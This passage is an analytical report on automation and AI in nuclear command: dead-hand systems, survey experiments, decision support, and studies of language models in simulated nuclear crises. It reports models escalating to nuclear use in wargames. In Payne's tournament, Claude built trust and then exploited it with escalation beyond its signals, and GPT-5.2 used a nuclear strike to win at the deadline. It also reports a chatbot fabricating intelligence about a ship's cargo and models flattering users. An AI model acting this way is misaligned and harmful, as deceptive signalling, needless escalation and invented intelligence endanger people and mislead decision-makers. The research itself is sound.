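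But Soviet planners had rejected launch on warning by the early 1970s, more than ten years before the 1984 test, so Perimeter cannot be the reason they chose to wait. They had no radars far enough forward to give leaders time to decide, and they expected enough weapons to survive. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 American targets. Perimeter made the policy of waiting safer to rely on at a time when the Pershings were making decapitation look easier.

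The secrecy around the system fits this purpose. An article in Slate recalls the complaint in the film *Dr. Strangelove* that a doomsday machine can't deter anyone if nobody knows about it. A secret system could still reassure its owners. However, the Soviet Union kept most military matters secret, so this secrecy is only weak evidence of what its leaders intended.

There is no direct evidence that Perimeter made any leader calmer. The war scare of 1983 came before Perimeter was tested, so it doesn't show how leaders would have behaved with the system in place. Podvig acknowledges that Soviet procedures technically allowed launch on warning, so frightened leaders could have abandoned the plan. In 2015, the Russian arms control specialist Vladimir Dvorkin was still urging both presidents, in *Stabilizing Decisions*, to give up launch on warning. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly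 allowed nuclear use after reliable data on a missile launch, though Podvig thinks this provision may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain.

Perimeter could also create a new danger. Because the preliminary command is easy to send, leaders might send it during a false alarm. A single accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion in Moscow could then satisfy both remaining conditions, by setting off the sensors and killing the people who would otherwise answer. The last safeguard would be the bunker crew, who would know very little about what had happened.

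### The American command rockets

The United States also had command rockets. From 1967 to 1991, its Emergency Rocket Communications System used a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri, fitted with radio transmitters instead of warheads. Commanders would record a launch order on the transmitter and fire the missile, which would broadcast the order to bombers and missile crews within range.

The system had no sensors to detect an attack and no way to determine whether the president was dead. After a person gave an order, the system relayed it to crews, who still had to check it and carry it out. Perimeter's rockets, by contrast, could bypass the receiving crews.

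### The case for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed going further than the Soviet Union did. They argued that new weapons could leave a president too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and a stealthy one might escape detection until very late.

They considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Or it could place missiles near its adversaries, so that those countries faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. All three had serious drawbacks, so they suggested a fourth, an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president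 had already approved, and direct the forces.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes how an American system might work. After taking office, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of that choice during an attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the adversary it was on. Podvig reports that Soviet officials discussed almost the same announcement in the 1980s and rejected it.

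The manual mode addresses a real weakness. Presidents do not take part in the regular exercises, and choosing among strikes is easier in peacetime than for the first time with missiles in the air. But a president can plan this way without an automatic mode.

The automatic mode would be more dangerous than Perimeter because it would automate launch on warning, responding to incoming weapons without waiting for an explosion. If alarms serious enough to prompt a threat assessment conference occurred as often as they did in the United States in 1979 and 1980, the chance of at least one during a two-week crisis would be about 10%. If the system wrongly treated one in a hundred of these alarms as real, switching it on for those two weeks would carry a roughly one in a thousand risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

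Lowther and McGiffin would reduce this risk by requiring several differently designed algorithms to agree and bringing in a person if they did not. They would also keep the rule that satellites and radar must both detect an attack. The second safeguard is stronger. Different algorithms can correct each other's mistakes, but they may all reach the same wrong answer if they read the same false data, as the four command posts did in November 1979.

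In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) argued that the new Russian weapons had changed little. He wrote that over long distances a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more time. The nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon can threaten ports but not Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could already threaten Washington during the Cold War. He added that American submarines at sea would survive to retaliate.

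O'Brien also doubted that software could handle the data it would receive, because an adversary would try to feed the sensors false information before a war and destroy them once it began. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that mastered the board game Go, but Go players can see every piece on the board. He preferred cheaper ways to protect the ability to retaliate: mobile command posts, British-style letters of last resort for submarines, and an Air Force One that could refuel in flight.

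These measures address most of the arguments for automation. A president might still die in a surprise cruise missile attack on Washington, but the submarines could retaliate on orders from a surviving successor or orders left in letters, and they do not have to fire within minutes. An automatic system is most useful for launching silo missiles before they are destroyed, but the speed this requires also makes a mistaken launch hardest to stop.

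Clingendael Spectator argues that supporters of a dead hand put too much faith in AI, while many opponents too readily assume that leaders will be careful and rational. The warning about human judgement is fair, but leaders' bad judgement is also a reason not to let them switch on a system that nobody can stop.

### Testing automated threats

Lowther and McGiffin want to use automation to deter an attack on the United States. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz asked whether an aggressor could use automation to get what it wants. A public threat commits a leader by making retreat damaging, and automation could go further by removing the choice to back down.

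The survey experiments use a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version he keeps control of the decision, and in the other he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if it detects the NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed that he has given the order.

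Schwartz and Horowitz first tested this with 800 British citizens, each of whom read an automated threat, a non-automated threat or a vaguer one. A second study of about 1,060 citizens dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision. In the third study, 117 members of parliament (MPs) read both the automated and the non-automated threat in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
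|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO attacked | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | No significant change, about 39% either way |
| Support for attacking despite the threat | Down; "strongly opposed" rose from 10.9% to 20% | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

The public results support the idea that automation makes a threat more credible, but between 42% and 47% of the first group still favoured using missiles or aircraft against the Russian forces. Automation also did not significantly increase their support for military spending or for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons, so an automated threat seemed to turn British opinion against Russia little more than an ordinary nuclear threat would.

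The MPs' answers are harder to explain. MPs were more willing to back down when the threat was automated, although they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters. The study did not test either explanation. The result could also be due to chance. If automation had no effect on any of the three outcomes and they were independent, the probability of at least one result this strong would still be about 6%.

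In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) said automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, without separating the MPs from the public. This overstates the results, because for MPs, the people in the sample closest to real decisions, the study found more willingness to back down but no increase in credibility.

All three studies also gave Putin an advantage he might not have in reality, because respondents learned that the system was definitely on. A real leader could announce an automatic system and secretly keep an override, so opponents would have to decide whether to believe the announcement, as with any other threat. The leader could demonstrate the system in a test, but that would not show whether he had left it running.

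### Why credibility and danger rise together

Removing a leader's power to stop a launch makes a nuclear threat more believable, because an opponent may otherwise expect the leader to lose his nerve. But the leader then cannot stop a launch that follows a false alarm.

Suppose a leader would refuse to launch 95% of the time after an opponent crossed his red line, and that sensors have a 2% chance of falsely reporting a crossing during a crisis. If he is equally likely to refuse after a false report, his threat is 5% credible and the risk of a mistaken launch is 0.1%. A fully automatic system raises both figures twentyfold, making the threat 100% credible and the risk of a mistaken launch 2%.

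A careful leader would do better than this, because he would be more suspicious of a false report than of a true one. If he refused to launch on 99% of false reports, the risk of a mistaken launch would be only 0.02%. Automation would then make the threat 20 times more credible and a mistaken launch 100 times more likely. Better sensors would reduce the danger without weakening the threat, but the trigger in the Estonian scenario would be hard to get right, because the system would have to recognise a conventional attack in the middle of a war, whereas Perimeter looks for nuclear explosions.

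Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident can help the side making the threat, because it gives the target another reason to back down. But the risk remains for as long as the system is on, even if the target complies fully, and the country that built the system would face retaliation for a launch nobody intended. The Soviet Union gave up the automatic version of Perimeter partly because it might prove impossible to stop, which is what a government using such a machine to make threats would want its opponent to believe.

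## AI as an aid to warning and advice

Most proposals for AI in nuclear command are for decision support, meaning software that gathers, sorts or interprets information, or proposes options, for a person who decides. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* describes a public debate in Washington in January 2025 at which both speakers assumed that a person would decide whether to launch. They disagreed about whether AI should help that person work out what is happening.

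### What the nuclear-armed states are doing

By late 2026 the American military was using AI widely in conventional operations, but there was little public sign of it in nuclear command. In June the defence analysts Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Their example of continuing work was cybersecurity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that American agencies have also used AI to check that an enemy's AI could not crack nuclear codes. Neither use affects how officers interpret a warning.

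Most warning software still seems to be in planning or development. Agahi reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for the Pentagon, plans to combine data from satellites, radars and other sources and look for connections that analysts might miss. Northrop Grumman's program to filter out false missile tracks was still in development in 2024. Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield in space, would also depend on AI, though the Inquirer notes that many experts consider it fanciful. Other ideas are only proposals, such as comparing the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier launches, or searching sensor readings for patterns that suggest a broken instrument.

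Evidence about conventional uses is much better. The Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, as part of a much larger system at Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, published a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes a memo about putting leading models in the hands of "our three million civilian and military personnel".

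The CIA had earlier used AI in a more limited way. According to Fortune (2024), a program alerted analysts outside working hours that something important might have happened, but could not describe it because the details were secret. The analysts had to come in and work out what it meant.

Less is publicly known about other countries. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, drew on patents, procurement records and articles in military journals. Such sources show what some Chinese officers and companies are working on, but not necessarily official policy. The claim that AI software runs part of Russia's Perimeter system is still unconfirmed.

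### Three kinds of help

| Use | Input | Output | Possible gain | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining sensor data | Satellite and radar readings, recordings of past launches | An object's track and the probability that it is a missile | Earlier assessments and fewer false alarms | Gives an unfamiliar or disguised object the wrong label |
| Interpreting an opponent | Intercepted messages, images, speeches, shipping records | An explanation of what the opponent is doing, or a forecast | More explanations to consider | Fills gaps in the evidence with plausible inventions |
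| Proposing options | An assessment of the situation, the forces available, the leader's aims | A list of responses with their likely effects | Options that a hurried staff would miss | Repeats any error in the assessment, or omits the option of waiting |

### More time and fewer false alarms

Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, made the case for AI in the 2025 debate, arguing that the sooner software can recognise a missile and predict its path, the longer leaders have to think. In Blair's timetable for a Russian attack, warning teams assess the satellite data between minutes one and four, so an instant assessment could give the president up to ten minutes to decide instead of seven. Software could not make the ground radars report sooner, because a missile has to rise above their horizon before they can detect it. Better analysis would also not shorten the five minutes that officers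 spend getting the president and his advisers onto a call.

Three more minutes would be valuable, but the actual gain could be smaller. In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, the political scientist Sankaran (2019) thought AI might bring only incremental improvements, because the warning system was already fast and highly automated. The United States began building computers in the early 1950s to sort radar data on Soviet bombers.

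Reducing false alarms may be more useful. Suppose software removed nine out of ten false alarms from the earlier example without discarding any real attacks. In calm times, the chance that an alarm signalled a real attack would then rise from 0.1% to 1%, and officers would have far fewer alarms to deal with.

Nobody can be sure that the software would never filter out a real attack. Paul Scharre, Mineiro's opponent in the debate, asked what data could be used to train a program for nuclear war, and answered, "Thankfully, we don't have one." Developers do have recordings of missile tests and space launches, so a program can learn what a rocket engine looks like from orbit. But they have to invent examples of a mass attack, and these will reflect their own ideas of how an enemy would begin a war.

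A good record in peacetime would not solve this problem. If a program had correctly dismissed the detections behind all 3,703 routine calls that American crews held in 1979 and early 1980, its error rate on similar detections would probably be below 0.08%. But nobody could estimate from this record how often the program would miss an attack, because none of the detections came from one.

An enemy would also try to deceive the software. If they knew which kinds of track the software discarded as false, they could try to make a real missile's track resemble one. They could also make harmless objects look like missiles in the period before an attack, so that officers learned to ignore the software's warnings.

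### An adviser that disputes the alarm

Sankaran wanted AI to do more than speed up analysis. He distinguished the stress of having too much information and too little time from the fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake. To help with that fear, he proposed a program that, when everyone else feared an attack, would present evidence that the alarm was false. Developers would train it on past false alarms, and it would examine a warning "from other diverse perspectives" as well as the technical one.

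His examples of people who had done this job were Petrov and Perroots. But in Perroots's case Soviet aircraft really were on alert, so he had no false alarm to expose. He had to judge why they were on alert, and a program trained on sensor errors would not have helped him much with that.

An AI program would have few past alarms to learn from, and the best-known ones had very different causes, from a faulty chip to sunlight on clouds, so the next one may resemble none of them. A program trained only on false alarms could also learn to call every alarm false, because that answer would be correct for every example in its training data.

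Suppose a better program correctly rejected 95% of false alarms but also wrongly rejected 10% of real attacks. In the severe crisis of the earlier example, an alarm from one sensor meant a 91% chance of attack. That chance would fall to about 51% if the program rejected the alarm and rise above 99% if it accepted it. But a program that always produced arguments against the alarm would leave the chance at 91%, because it would do so whether or not missiles were coming.

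Even a program that presented only one side of the case could help if it gave officers facts to check. In September 1983, such a program might have calculated that the sun, the satellite and the missile fields in Montana were aligned. In November 1979, it might have shown that all four command posts were displaying data from the same computers, and that the sensors' direct feeds showed no launches. Officers could have confirmed either point without trusting the program's overall judgement.

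These checks are easier to think of now that investigators have explained the alarms. But the principle is useful because officers can't trace how a large AI model reaches an answer as they can trace a radar track back to a radar. If they ask the model for its reasons, its explanation may not describe what led to the answer.

### Seeing the opponent's view

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, who have written about how leaders come to trust each other, think AI could help leaders interpret an opponent. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises their argument. They say AI can offer an unemotional view and help leaders consider several motives for the same action. But it cannot feel fear or trust, which influence human decisions, so they want it to complement human judgement, not replace it.

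Such a program could be useful because, as Jervis argued, people find it hard to imagine that anyone is afraid of them. During Able Archer 83, it might have prompted American officers to consider how a nuclear exercise would look to someone in Moscow who expected a surprise attack. It could also have put American operations and Soviet reactions on one timeline, which officials told the Advisory Board they had been unable to do. It could have built this timeline without understanding fear, but only with access to secret information about both the operations and the reactions.

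A program's interpretation also depends on the assumptions people build into it, as it did with the KGB's computer model. A language model can consider many more explanations than that model could, but it can also write a convincing account of an opponent's fears without any evidence about that opponent. Because language models tend to agree with the person asking, a leader who already suspected an attack could easily get a well-written case for that suspicion.

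President Trump has reportedly used a chatbot for advice on a military operation. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a letter to Trump from two Democratic members of Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia. They cited reports that in December 2025 he "spent hours" in the Oval Office talking to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. He reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro, the kind of question that leaders usually put to intelligence analysts. It is not clear how much the answer influenced him.

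### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military. It said, wrongly, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the mistake on CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) relays an account from CNN's sources. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as an ordinary intelligence report. The military prepared to intercept the ship, aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready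 to board. Officials called off the operation only after they examined the intelligence behind the report more closely and discovered the chatbot's error.

CNN based its story on four anonymous sources. One of them called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is that source's judgement. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but war would also have depended on how China chose to respond. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

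The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) reports that a defence official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports but said the department was committed to rigorous verification. Three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish what had gone wrong.

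If CNN's account is right, the second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. The chatbot gave the analyst one uncertain claim, but once AI had put it into the usual format, readers had no obvious way to tell it from ordinary intelligence work. NORAD dealt with a similar problem after June 1980 by changing the format of its test messages. The equivalent here would be a label showing which statements came from a model and what evidence supported them. Schuler writes that, according to CNN, the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

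People caught the error, as they had in 1980. They had time because a ship moves slowly and the military needed to prepare before boarding it. An officer with a false missile warning would have only minutes to look at the evidence behind it.

The senators also asked about an American strike on 28 February that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Agahi writes that it killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. According to press reports, an AI targeting system had relied on outdated geographical data. If so, the system could have processed its data correctly and still produced a terrible result.

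The Pentagon has been slow to build its oversight of AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office responsible for the safe use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Congress's auditors found that 29 of the 64 measures in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April.

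### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. It was a danger in nuclear warning long before language models. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who thought the system reduced the decision-maker's role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, some received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser sounded.

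People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. Whether people changed their answers also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

The participants were members of the public identifying aircraft in a survey, so the result may not apply to trained officers in a real crisis. The researchers also did not assign knowledge of AI at random, so they could not show that teaching people about AI would make them more careful. But the finding is a reason for concern about a plan to give AI models to three million people, many of whom will have only a little experience with them.

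Suppose a program gets 1% of its answers wrong, and an officer who checks its work finds 90% of the errors. If the officer checks every answer, only 0.1% of answers will contain an uncaught error. If he checks just one in five, that figure rises to 0.82%. A human is in the loop either way, but with the partial checks he catches only 18% of the errors.

Scharre worried that a reliable program would make officers less careful. The program could be accurate for years in peacetime, then fail in a new kind of crisis after officers had stopped checking it. Too little trust can also be deadly, as it was when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* acted against their own system's correct data.

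### More options and a faster pace

No nuclear-armed government has said that it uses AI to propose nuclear strikes, but software could produce strike plans faster than planners at US Strategic Command can. Given data on the available forces, it could prepare many more options and estimate the damage from each. The president would then depend less on plans that officers had written years earlier for a different crisis.

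The program's estimates of physical damage might be good, because they depend on the weapons and their targets. Its predictions of how the enemy would respond would be much weaker. The list of options could also influence the president. If planners asked only for strike options, the list might leave out waiting or sending a private message. A convenient list of small nuclear strikes could make it easier to use nuclear weapons at all.

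Faster planning by one country can leave its opponent less time to decide. If AI cuts the time a country needs to prepare an attack from 60 minutes to 20, its opponent has 40 fewer minutes to notice the preparations and decide what they mean. The opponent may respond by keeping its forces on higher alert or letting junior commanders act sooner. If both countries use AI to plan faster, each could save time on its own analysis and still end up with less time to decide.

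American officials have mostly presented speed as an advantage. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said speed defines victory in the age of AI, according to Europa Press. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Feng that the danger comes when speed takes precedence over verification. Both could be right in different situations. A commander defending against a conventional missile may have to act in seconds, but the officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship needed time to read the intelligence. Mineiro's three extra minutes would help a president only if nobody responded by asking for an earlier decision.

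### Can AI handle an unfamiliar crisis?

Scharre's broadest objection in January 2025 was that "Humans can flexibly respond to novel conditions, and AI can't." He said AI systems were "effectively blind" outside their training data, and that he would expect one to fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis.

This is out of date as a description of AI in general. By late 2026 AI systems had proved mathematical theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, so the systems could not have copied the proofs from their training data. The best systems were also predicting world events about as well as professional forecasters. Forecasting is closer than proving theorems to the work of an intelligence analyst, who also has to judge unprecedented situations.

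But these successes do not show that a warning program would work in a nuclear war. A program that classifies missile tracks may be much narrower than the models that prove theorems, and could mislabel an object unlike those in its training data. Mathematicians and computers can check a proof, and forecasters eventually find out what happened. But an officer facing a nuclear alarm may have to act before anyone knows whether the program is right, and without any record of how it performed in earlier nuclear attacks.

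People lack that record too. A president's instincts about nuclear war fail Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, as do a machine's judgements. Petrov did respond flexibly to a new situation, but he relied on an assumption about how the United States would start a war, and the assumption could have been wrong.

Scharre's other argument has held up better. He pointed out that self-driving cars sometimes made fatal mistakes despite abundant data from real roads, and that nuclear command had "zero tolerance for failures". The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo likewise failed at a fairly ordinary task rather than in an unprecedented crisis.

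Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but just as many could get through if analysts stop checking. Suppose the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and analysts who used to catch 90% of the errors stop checking because the model is nearly always right. The rate of uncaught errors would be 0.1% both before and after the improvement.

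## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

An analyst can check a chatbot's claim about a ship's cargo against other intelligence, but its advice on whether to threaten an opponent or back down is harder to check because nobody sees what the other choice would have led to. Researchers have therefore put language models in charge of invented governments, or had them advise real governments in simulated crises, and recorded their choices. The models sometimes choose nuclear options, but it is less clear how much this is due to the models and how much to the rules of the games.

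### Two experiments from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated 14 days of dealings between eight invented countries. One language model played all eight countries in each run, and the researchers tried five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. Some runs began calmly, and others began with an invasion or a cyberattack.

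All five models escalated, even when the scenario started calmly, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when they would. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

GPT-4-Base escalated the most and was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to give more of the answers people prefer. The result suggests that the training encourages restraint, but the evidence is weak because only one model lacked it, and models without it are also worse at following instructions.

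In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues had language models and national security experts play the same game about a US-China clash in the Taiwan Strait. The two groups played separately, so the researchers could compare their choices directly. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, write more cautiously that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". They also point out that the game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether models are more willing than experts to use nuclear weapons.

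### A tournament between three models

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published the best-known experiment in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had more and better nuclear weapons, while Beta had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21.

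Each turn, a model first assessed the situation, including its opponent's credibility and its own judgement, and then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose an action and a public signal of what it would do, and the two did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder like Herman Kahn's, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw a description of each action but not its score, which ranged from −95 to 1,000. The side with the higher score gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game.

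| Model | Games at or above "tactical use" (450) | Games at or above "strategic threat" (850) | Games with all-out nuclear war (1,000) | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both by accident | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages count both sides of the games that models played against themselves, and the wins leave those games out.

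### What the 95% figure means

Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games and that at least one side reached the level he labels tactical use in 95%. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* covered the second finding, reporting that at least one model had used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gave the same percentage for threats and alerts. The two accounts describe different findings, so the difference between them is not evidence that the press misread the paper.

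The second figure is higher than any single model's rate because either player could reach that level. Across all three models, a player did so 76% of the time. If two players each did so independently, at least one would in 94% of games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) overstated the result in reporting that all the models used tactical weapons repeatedly in nearly all simulations, since GPT-5.2 did not reach that level in about a third of its games.

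The label is also misleading because it covers every action that scored 450 or more, including two threats: aiming at major cities while demanding surrender (850), and a final warning before a strategic strike (950). Claude described the first as "staying below actual nuclear use". Payne reports three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these threats came in three different games where no nuclear weapon was ever used, the number of games with a nuclear strike would fall from 20 to 17.

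### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Excluding the game it played against itself, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its four games without a deadline and in all eight with one. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

However, the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. One included the statement that "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." Another, about regime survival, followed a mention of the nuclear taboo with the words "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

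The best evidence that the deadline mattered comes from a contest over mining rights, where nobody's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and chose a limited nuclear strike, writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Researchers would need to run each scenario with and without a deadline to isolate the deadline's effect.

The deadline set the number of turns and did not give the models less time to think, so it did not reproduce the time pressure a president would face after a missile warning. Because nothing after the last turn counted, GPT-5.2 could use a nuclear weapon to win the mining rights without facing retaliation. A real leader would have to deal with the response. The result is therefore better evidence that GPT-5.2 adapts to the rules of a game than that it would act rashly in an emergency. It is still concerning, because an official could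 describe a real crisis to a model as a last chance.

### Accidents that only escalate

The game also included random accidents. Once a player's action reached the nuclear part of the ladder, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher. The player learned that this was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games.

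Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, and Gemini deliberately chose the third. GPT-5.2 had chosen the final warning in one of the accidental wars and several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", in the other. The game's accident rule turned both choices into attacks on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war, but he makes clear in the main text that it did not. Even without the accident rule, GPT-5.2 would have used nuclear weapons in one of its two cases.

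An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the simulated accidents could only escalate the conflict. In a real crisis, an action might go further than leaders intended, but an order might also fail to arrive or an officer might refuse to carry it out. The reported totals include the accidents, so they overstate how far the models chose to escalate. Some of the "tactical use" may have been accidental, since an ordinary nuclear threat was only one rung below a limited nuclear strike on the escalation ladder. A player that made ten nuclear-level moves, each with a 10% chance of an accident, would have a 65% chance of at least one accident.

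No model told its opponent that an action had been unintended, although the prompts asked the models to consider doing so. People can fail in the same way, as India did when it took two days to acknowledge its accidental missile launch in 2022. Payne also faults the models for treating their opponents' accidents as deliberate, but a player that saw only the action had little reason to suspect an accident.

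### Why did no model make a concession?

Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model chose any of them. The mildest action that any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of all choices. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

The game's rules explain at least part of the models' behaviour. The player that chose the less escalatory action lost territory, and the game could not end in a negotiated settlement. Several scenarios included warnings that a player that backed down would lose its allies or encourage other challengers. All-out nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. This removed the threat of retaliation, which is the main reason not to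 start a nuclear war.

Other games have a similar bias. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes one whose instructions opened by naming nuclear and military victory as the ways to win, and mentioned peace only as a way to force a draw. According to the paper, this plausibly affected the results.

The models responded differently to the same incentives, so incentives explain only part of their behaviour. In the scenario that encouraged a first strike, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn of one game. Claude began another by returning its forces to their starting positions, writing that acting on doubtful intelligence could cause "the very nuclear exchange I'm trying to prevent". When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over leadership of an alliance, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering using nuclear weapons.

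### Bluffs and threats

Payne found that GPT-5.2 and Claude did roughly what they had signalled about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini half the time. When the stakes were low, Claude matched its signal in 84% of cases, but it went beyond its signal in 60% to 70% of its more escalatory actions. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Some of Claude's explanations support this interpretation. In one that Payne (2026) quotes in *Shall we play a game?*, Claude wrote that the opponent probably expected restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

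But his way of measuring honesty probably exaggerates the pattern. He counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points. Near the bottom of the ladder, large military exercises (40) and attacks deep inside the opponent's territory (90) are 50 points apart, so a player could announce exercises, carry out attacks and still count as honest. Most of the nuclear rungs are 75 to 150 points apart, so going one rung beyond the signal usually counted as a mismatch. Accidents would also have pushed some nuclear actions above their signals.

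Each player saw its opponent's signal only on the next turn, when it could also see what the opponent had done. A signal could therefore affect a player's reputation, but it could not deter the opponent before both sides moved, so it could not work as threats do in Schelling's or Fearon's theories.

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents, who de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions and 27% of explicit conditional threats. But he counted a threat as a failure when the opponent stayed where it was, even if the threat was only meant to stop it from going further. He also does not say how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened. Without that comparison, a rate of 27% could mean that threats helped, made no difference or made things worse.

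### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

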